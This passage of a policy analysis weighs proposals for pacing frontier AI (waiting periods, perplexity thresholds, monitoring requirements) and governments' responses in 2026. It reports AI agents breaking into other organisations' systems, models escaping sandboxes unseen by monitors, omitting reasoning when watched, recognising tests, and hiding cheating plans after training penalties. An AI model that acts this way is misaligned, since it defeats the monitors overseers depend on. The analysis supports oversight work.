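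Examiners can also measure a bank against agreed figures, such as how much capital it holds for each dollar of risky loans, but evaluators have no such figure for alignment. Even in banking, access has not always prevented failures. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

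thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have both fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. This is a real difficulty. An evaluator who worked with several developers would learn the most valuable secrets of each. But a company that decides for itself what to withhold can also withhold evidence of danger. A law could reduce the conflict by letting evaluators see everything and restricting what they may publish or take to another company, which is roughly how banking supervision works.

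### A waiting period for new models

Amodei wants to stop companies before they reach "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding the process. He considers it unremarkable to use AI for routine research tasks, such as writing code to filter training data.

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make later frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the limit to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running out of control.

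A fixed wait before a company can use a new model would slow development more as development speeds up. Suppose a company produces a much better model every 180 days and would like to use each one immediately to build the next. A 60-day wait would leave the new model available for 120 of those 180 days. If the cycle shortened to 90 days, the model would be available for only 30, and with a 60-day cycle the company could not use it to build the next one at all. The wait would not stop AI research, because the company could keep using its older models.

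Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater".

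Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait in place until AI automates its own research would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He expects less from Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run, which he thinks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues.

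Work on alignment and security is exempt from the 14-day wait, but Tech Trenches asks who will separate it from work on capabilities. Much research serves both purposes. For instance, a faster way to train models lets safety researchers run more experiments and also improves the next model. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. The evaluator would need a record of every job that used the new model, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic has not said anyone will keep or publish one.

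### Blocking models that outrun their safeguards

Under the fifth principle, the government could block a company from training or deploying a model that had passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. In practice, this would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to show that its safeguards had kept up. To block a model after a failed test, by contrast, officials would have to find that it posed an unacceptable risk.

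The rule works only if officials can recognise adequate safeguards, and Lifland does not think they should rely on that now. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance without deciding whether a model was aligned, so a cap would slow development even if nobody could tell how dangerous the next model was. But safety researchers need computing power too, and if the law exempted them, companies would have a reason to describe more of their work as safety research.

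### OpenAI's rising limits

OpenAI proposed two principles of its own on 30 November: superintelligence should be limited in how capable it becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved or people became more capable.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman wrote that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the immediate term. He expects that society will soon afterwards have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be. A developer could overcome these early limits with better safety research, but research alone could not settle the later question, because it would arise even if alignment were perfect.

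Developers need some way to measure capability if they are to agree on thresholds. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

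perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 2.079, which average 1.213. The perplexity is the exponential of 1.213, or about 3.36. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

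In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki gave some of the company's scores as log-perplexity, which is the average before the exponential step and would be 1.213 in the example above. The table converts his figures on the usual assumption that he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
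| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

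The differences look small because perplexity averages over many easy predictions. The typical probability given to the correct token (its geometric mean) rose only from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model that scored 0.76.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. He does not propose a number for the limit, but he says developers should have shared norms for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.7 range by the time anyone first uses one. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring research would keep pace.

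### Comparing one developer's score with another's

Two perplexity scores are comparable only if both models were tested on the same text. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, and code is usually more predictable than ordinary prose. A rival that tested a better model on novels could easily report a worse score.

Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose the four tokens in the example above make up a 16-character phrase. Multiplying their probabilities gives the whole phrase a probability of 1 in 128. A second model might split the phrase into two longer tokens and give it the same probability. It has predicted the phrase equally well, but its perplexity is about 11.3 because perplexity averages the same uncertainty over half as many tokens.

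Developers can correct for this by measuring bits per byte. A probability of 1 in 128 equals 7 bits of uncertainty, since 128 is 2 to the power of 7. If each character takes one byte, both models score 7/16, or about 0.44 bits per byte.

Microsoft has already shown that its models can be compared directly with OpenAI's. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. The comparison is possible because Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test text and splits text into tokens the same way. Suleyman said that comparisons with other developers would need different test sets and perhaps a different measure, bits per byte.

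Perplexity has practical advantages over the thresholds in other proposals. It reflects improvements in methods, which compute does not. Developers can also estimate it before they train the full model, unlike a benchmark score, so a company could have some warning that its next model would cross a limit.

### Abilities that the score would miss

A model's average score on ordinary text may be a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. If a model learned to exploit a rare flaw in an operating system, its predictions might improve for only a handful of tokens in every million, which would hardly change its perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

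The score also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining, when developers now train models to reason at length. This training makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over much of the same period, the length of software task that OpenAI's best model could complete half the time rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, those years would have counted as almost no progress.

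A given perplexity is also hard to interpret "relative to people". Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were already worse than fairly small language models at predicting the next token. By this measure, AI passed humans long ago, when it still could not do most office jobs. Comparing AI with people would require other evaluations.

Developers also cannot space the limits evenly. Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Lowering the score on OpenAI's test text from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only 22% if it were 0.4. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor.

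A company trying to stay under a limit would want its model to seem worse at prediction than it was, the opposite of ordinary cheating on benchmarks. It could choose a test text unlike anything in its training data. It could also test the finished chatbot instead of the original model, since training a model for conversation often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. Or it could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the rest of its compute to teach the model to reason, which would not break a rule based only on perplexity.

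An independent evaluator could prevent the first two tricks by choosing a secret text and running the test on the original model. Companies seldom let outsiders use that version, so OpenAI's scheme would probably need something like Amodei's embedded evaluators. The third is harder to prevent. Developers would need a separate limit on what the finished model can do, and their benchmarks for measuring its abilities would keep going out of date.

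### Why monitoring comes first

OpenAI wants the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that a monitor can trigger automatic safeguards or call for human review when a system does something worrying. A common method is to have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning, and stop the other model before it does harm.

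An agent's actions are often hard to understand without its reasoning. An agent that downloads a file and opens a connection to another computer may be doing routine maintenance or preparing a break-in. A monitor can tell which if the agent writes out its plan. Otherwise, the monitor has to infer the purpose from the commands alone, and it will either miss some attacks or interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

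Monitoring is a sensible place to start because nobody can yet confirm that a model is aligned, while developers can measure a monitor's performance more directly. They can tell a model to attempt something forbidden in a simulation, then count how often the monitor catches it. The test is limited because a model told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted. But it produces a number that outsiders could check, and no similar test exists for a model's values.

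In December 2026 AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected. Recent models could solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and were better at leaving something out of that reasoning when told to. They were also more likely than earlier models to escape weakly protected simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions.

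AISI obtained these results under test conditions and did not measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use. Models still found it hard to keep something out of very long passages of reasoning, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

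OpenAI also reports that models have become harder to monitor as they became more capable. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse still as models reach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.7, and models to get better at detecting when they are being tested. If he is right, this is the best argument for pairing a perplexity limit with a monitoring requirement. Even if perplexity is a poor guide to a model's hacking skill, developers may be able to use it to tell when their checks are about to become less reliable.

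OpenAI has not said how well a developer must be able to monitor its model. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that his proposal leaves open what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it. Almost any model could meet a weak milestone, but a strict one might stop development for years, since nobody knows whether a successor to today's monitors is possible.

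### A model that passes its tests but cannot be read

Suppose a company has a model with a log-perplexity of 0.73. It refuses every request for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and outside testers cannot trick it into helping. The company's earlier models wrote out their plans in full, but this one writes a few bland sentences that reveal nothing about how it reached its decisions. The company wants to use it for its own AI research and then sell it.

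80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The model's testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe.

Under Amodei's principles, the company would have to admit in its risk assessment that it could no longer follow the model's reasoning. An embedded evaluator could confirm this and check whether any other monitoring worked. The model would pass the mandatory tests for misuse, but its good behaviour in those for loss of control would prove little if it could recognise a test. The company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve its successors. It could then go ahead, even if the model's reasoning was no easier to follow, unless the agency extended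 the wait or used its power to block the model.

The agency's strongest grounds for blocking the model would be the fifth principle, because the company's capabilities had advanced while its monitoring had worsened. But officials would have to decide that the model had passed a capability threshold. They would also have to reject the argument, which the company would surely make, that good protection against misuse made up for poor monitoring.

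OpenAI's scheme would give a clearer answer, but the answer would depend heavily on where developers set the first limit. Lower scores mean more capable models. If the limit were 0.75, this model would have crossed it, and the company should not have let that happen without showing that it could monitor the model, even if the model passed the misuse tests. If the limit were 0.70, the model would still be within it, and the perplexity rule would not restrict the model however unreadable it was. Only the "other evaluations", which OpenAI has not specified, could do so. As long as the scheme was voluntary, the company could cross the limit anyway.

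The two schemes would work better together. A perplexity limit could serve as one of the thresholds that Amodei leaves to the agency. Embedded evaluators could check the scores that OpenAI would otherwise have to accept without verification. A law would also need a monitoring test for models that had not reached the limit, because a company could make its model unreadable through later training without changing its perplexity.

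To get approval, the company might try to make the model's reasoning readable again by penalising suspicious or uninformative passages in training, but this could make matters worse. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide those plans and often went on cheating. A monitoring standard would therefore have to test whether a model's written reasoning matched what it did, because a model could pass a readability test by writing a plausible account of something else.

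## How governments have responded

The developers' fourth premise depends on governments, because only they can force a reluctant company to follow a shared standard. By December 2026 most large governments had accepted that advanced AI carries serious risks, but no international body had the power to restrict it. The binding rules came from the European Union, China and some American states, and each covered only companies that did business there.

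| Measure | Binding? | Who it covers | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Yes, with fines | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| China's rules for generative AI | Yes | Companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China | August 2023, with labelling rules since September 2025 |
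| California's disclosure law | Yes, with fines | Developers of the largest models | January 2026 |
| US export controls on a particular model | Yes | The model's developer | Whenever the Commerce Department imposes them, as in June 2026 |
| Draft US bill to halt dangerous models | Not law | Frontier developers | No date |
| White House accord | No | The six companies that signed | 29 September 2026 |
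| US–China arrangement on AI incidents | A promise between governments | The two governments, not companies | Agreed in September 2026 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Chinese developers and users | 14 September 2026 |
| Paris Call for AI Security | No | 18 heads of state and government, and 11 AI leaders | Open for signature by November 2026 |
| G20 principles under Britain's presidency | No | G20 members | 2027 at the earliest |
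| UN framework for managing AI risk | Does not exist yet | UN member states | The Secretary-General wants it by November 2027 |

### The Security Council meeting

As president of the UN Security Council in September 2026, France called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave the reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every such incident. The Council had discussed AI before but had never focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

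The four guests who spoke were Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among them, although Reuters had reported that they would take part, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026).

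Bengio made the most far-reaching requests. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. He wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to share incident reports. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* reports that he also asked for independent evaluations, licences for the most advanced systems and legal liability for developers.

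Bengio also disputed the developers' third premise in front of two people who rely on it. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Altman answered that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, which concedes Bengio's point only for short delays.

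Altman's requests largely repeated the plan for linked standards that OpenAI had published earlier that week. According to Stanciuc, Altman added that the standards should not protect established companies and should suit developers of both open and closed models.

Amodei asked for three kinds of cooperation. He wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's promises. Finally, he called for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of serious incidents. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he told the Council that progress needed to continue for only "a year or two, perhaps less" to produce his country of geniuses. That puts powerful AI no later than September 2028, slightly later than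 the window he gave in June, though "perhaps less" allows for the earlier dates.

Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, was the least alarmed of the four. He wanted developers to respond to incidents by sharing full records of what their agents did, so that others could learn to defend themselves. He considered the biggest risk to be an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. The Indian Express reported that his staff had used a Chinese open model to analyse the attack because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. For Delangue, a rule that restricted powerful models to a few companies would have left his own company worse defended.

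The Council has the legal power to act on some of these requests, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it adopt resolutions that bind every member state. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all countries to pass laws barring terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every country to outlaw the use of AI to make biological weapons, which is close to Amodei's narrowest request. Any of the five permanent members could veto such a resolution.

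The meeting produced no written agreement, according to Lautier's *OpenAI et Anthropic demandent à l'ONU d'encadrer l'IA, Washington refuse*. Latvia suggested an informal group of experts to continue the Council's work. Greece argued that the Council should examine AI's effects on peace and security but leave technical rules to other bodies. This division of labour is reasonable because test methods are changing quickly.

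### Washington's reasons for refusing a global regulator

Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". A News explains in *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) that Trump had used "superintelligence" the day before to mean AI in general. Kratsios also called the United States "the leader in frontier superintelligence", which makes sense only if the word covers existing models. The United States is therefore rejecting global control of today's AI as well as limits on a future system that outperforms everyone.

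An executive order of 29 September made this usage official. It required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The 60 days ended on 28 November. If a law used the word this broadly, a ban on superintelligence would also ban ordinary chatbots, so anyone drafting such a ban would need a different term.

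Kratsios's main argument was about accountability. Americans elect the people who make their laws, but voters could not remove the head of a global regulator who made a bad decision about American companies. He urged other countries to legislate for their own citizens too. Altman partly agrees, since he told the Council that governments accountable to their people should shape the most important decisions. But the argument works less well for people harmed by another country's AI. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal, and Australians have no vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI.

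Kratsios also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and argued that international bodies should help countries build expertise by sharing good practice. This is a serious objection to detailed global rules. Researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe, and 193 governments would find it hard to revise a treaty each time a test went out of date. The objection is weaker against shared measurements and incident reports, because they help governments understand the technology. It also applies to national laws, which he supports.

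Trump made an economic argument, telling the General Assembly that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that he would not stifle its growth, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. A global rule would threaten that lead if American companies obeyed it and Chinese ones secretly did not. If inspectors could catch cheating on both sides, a rule that slowed both countries would leave the lead roughly unchanged. The strength of Trump's argument therefore depends largely on how well inspectors could verify compliance.

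He also doubts that the danger is real. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported that, in the week before the General Assembly's main debate, he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". At the UN he was milder, promising that the government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. That department can prosecute people who break existing laws, but it does not test models before release.

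Kratsios supported some forms of cooperation, including diplomacy on new technology and the exchange of good practice. This leaves room for the US-led voluntary standards that OpenAI wants, but current US policy rules out an international agency with power over American developers.

Other governments had different reasons for caution. Russia's representative said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Consensus would give every participant a veto. Pakistan warned that a slowdown must not become "a new form of access control", FrenchWeb reported. The Democratic Republic of the Congo objected to developing countries having to apply standards they had too little part in writing. Giving a regulator a broader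 membership could address the last two objections, which are about who would write the rules, but it would not address the American objection.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six days after the Council met, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Their companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

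1. Monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, with controls to stop models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the monitoring and controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

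The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and sets no penalties. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

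The controls would still have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had left its best monitoring off, and a team assigned to check it might have noticed. Unlike many earlier commitments, the accord also applies to unreleased models, because it covers training.

Its weakness is that the auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designed a monitor to read one in every hundred of its agents' actions, an auditor could correctly report that the monitor was doing so, even if 1% was far too little to catch an attack. The government does not appoint the auditors or choose a testing method, and the companies agreed to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. None of the four layers would slow development or require a company to tell the government about an incident.

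A public promise can have some legal force even without penalties of its own. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads its customers. A signatory that advertised outside audits but never had any could therefore face FTC action, though one that had weak audits and described them accurately probably would not.

The signing showed that the administration separates safety from regulation. Two weeks after calling fears of extinction a hoax, Trump signed a document about preventing AI from hacking systems or helping with biological and chemical threats. He accepted that companies should control these risks but did not accept that anyone should force them to. He has since set up a Super Intelligence Force, and in November he again said he opposed robust regulation. New legal duties for developers would have to come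 from Congress or from an agency using powers Congress has already granted.

### What the Fable 5 shutdown revealed

The Commerce Department used such a power in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and another new model worldwide. The department's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than an AI law. The Act lets it restrict exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Officials can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product, without first publishing a general rule, and the company has little scope to challenge the decision in court.

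The government can therefore act against a released model within days, probably much faster than any of the proposed regulators would. But export controls restrict transfers to foreigners and were not designed for AI safety. They do not directly prevent an American company from training a dangerous model or using it in its own research, though they can disrupt that work, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States may count as an export. Officials can also impose a control without a safety test, and they are not required to lift it if the model later passes one.

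In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents emergency powers. It required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Because a new president can revoke such an order, it is a poor basis for standards that other countries are supposed to trust.

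Under the draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October, the Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent risk of serious harm. This would protect companies against arbitrary decisions better than an export control does, and the government could act even if the model had no foreign customers. But imminence is hard to prove when a danger may become visible only after a model has escaped, and OpenAI itself did not know about the Hugging Face attack until it was over. The bill would be most useful after a first incident had shown what a model could do.

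State law covers some of the gap. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish their safety procedures and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let California block a model, and a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford the fine.

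### China's position

China wants the UN to play the central role in AI governance, a role the United States refuses to give it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also said that large technology companies should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

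Much of the speech was about American power. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" by monopolising technology and pressing other countries to choose sides. He warned that rival blocs would end up with incompatible technical standards, which would endanger global security. China Daily had made a similar complaint about Amodei's September essay. According to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, Fu told the Council in late November that countries should not stretch the idea of national security too far or put up technological barriers. American controls on advanced chips are the obvious example of both practices.

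Chinese officials have made several proposals of their own. The Bulgarian site Pogled.info reports that Xi Jinping presented plans at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference, including one for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations attended a later briefing at the UN and supported the idea. ECNS's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026) lists three more Chinese initiatives, on training officials and experts in poorer countries, on global governance and on using AI across the economy. China has also run three training workshops for nearly 200 representatives of UN member states.

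These proposals address the complaints of Pakistan and the Congo better than anything Altman or Amodei has suggested. They do much less about loss of control, because a country could join all of them without admitting an inspector or delaying a model. Fu also asked countries to promote open-source AI, which is hard to combine with a cap on capability because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. China also has a commercial interest in promoting open-source AI, since its developers lead in open models.

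China is stricter at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content, and many must pass a security assessment before launch. Companies must also label AI-generated material. These rules deal mainly with information and public order and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public. An agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory's internal test might break China's hacking laws, but the generative AI rules would have done little to prevent the escape.

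On 14 September 2026 Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates a list of risks and recommends ways to reduce them, according to Zhang. The 2025 version already included the danger that people could lose control of AI. The framework is guidance, not law, but it gives American and Chinese officials a common subject to discuss. Fu said that people must always keep the final decision in military uses of AI, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

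### A warning system between Washington and Beijing

The day after the Council meeting, Trump received Xi at the White House. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Before the visit, American and Chinese officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, Arab News reported. During the visit, the two governments agreed on an incident hotline, which the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal.

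If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese power companies, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. A quick warning that the agents were out of control, with details of how to stop them, could prevent that. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to send each other similar warnings about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither side had to trust the other's intentions, because both would suffer from a misunderstanding.

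However, governments can use a hotline to share only what they know. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after their access ended, and Google kept quiet about its own case for about two months. The White House accord does nothing to shorten such delays. To make the hotline reliable, both countries would need to require their developers to report serious incidents to their own governments quickly enough for a warning to reach the other side before it responded.

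The threshold may also be too high. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, so American officials could reasonably have decided that it did not affect national security and told nobody. A warning would still have been useful to Chinese developers, whose own agents might have the same fault. Each government also has to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

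The hotline doesn't bind any company or limit what either country can build. It matters for the developers' argument mainly because the Trump administration agreed to it in the same week that it rejected global governance. The administration will evidently accept an arrangement with China when the benefit is clear and no outside body gets power over American companies.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further than any other government in writing binding rules for frontier models. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If a developer trained the model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes the model could pose a "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

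These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

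The Commission is planning investigations, and the summer's incidents could test how far the Act applies. It does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, so on a plain reading the Act does not cover their escape from an internal test. The Commission could reply that, under the Act, developers are expected to manage systemic risks over a model's whole life, including before release. Its case would be stronger for the remaining agents, which were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI could still argue that it was using them for research.

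The European Commission would have considerable power over a company that wanted to sell a dangerous model in Europe, but little over one that kept the model in California to automate its research. China's rules have the same gap, since they concern services offered to the public. Altman's criticism that safety policies focused too much on finished models applies equally to these laws and to companies' own policies.

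The law also took a long time. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and more than five years passed before anyone could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add most of those rules later because the original proposal had hardly considered such models. The EU could finish the law because its members had already accepted common institutions that can overrule them, and a global version would have to start without such institutions.

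FrenchWeb pointed out that no EU institution spoke at the Security Council, although the EU already had a legal framework for the risks under discussion. The Council hears mainly from states, so this was not a snub. But nobody compared the standards Altman and Amodei wanted with the duties their companies already have in Europe.

### Britain, France and the UN's timetable

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, welcomed the developers' warnings most warmly. "We cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government," he said in *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. He called for rigorous testing, for governments to have a clear view of what developers are doing, and for stronger defences against incidents that testing fails to prevent.

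Miliband based that view on an offer from the companies, which he urged them to honour. The British government's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' agreement to test their frontier models. It has learned a great deal this way, including how much harder models are becoming to monitor, but a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

Miliband promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 and to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. But its members adopt joint statements by consensus, and those statements are not binding. Britain could probably get agreement on voluntary standards for testing and reporting, but the United States would block anything resembling a regulator.

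France wants more enforceable rules. At the end of August, Barrot called for a "discipline of AI", with evaluation before deployment, monitoring afterwards and states sharing information after serious incidents, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that he told the Council AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them. This is close to Amodei's idea of pacing. Sada El-Balad reported that on 30 October, after an online meeting organised by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, Barrot asked for common rules and ways to make sure that developers follow them.

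France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has suggested a way to enforce such rules without a global regulator. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. If the EU and a few other large economies adopted Macron's proposal, an American or Chinese developer that refused would lose many customers. This would not deter a developer that expected superintelligence to be worth far more than those markets. Principles are also easier to accept than specific tests.

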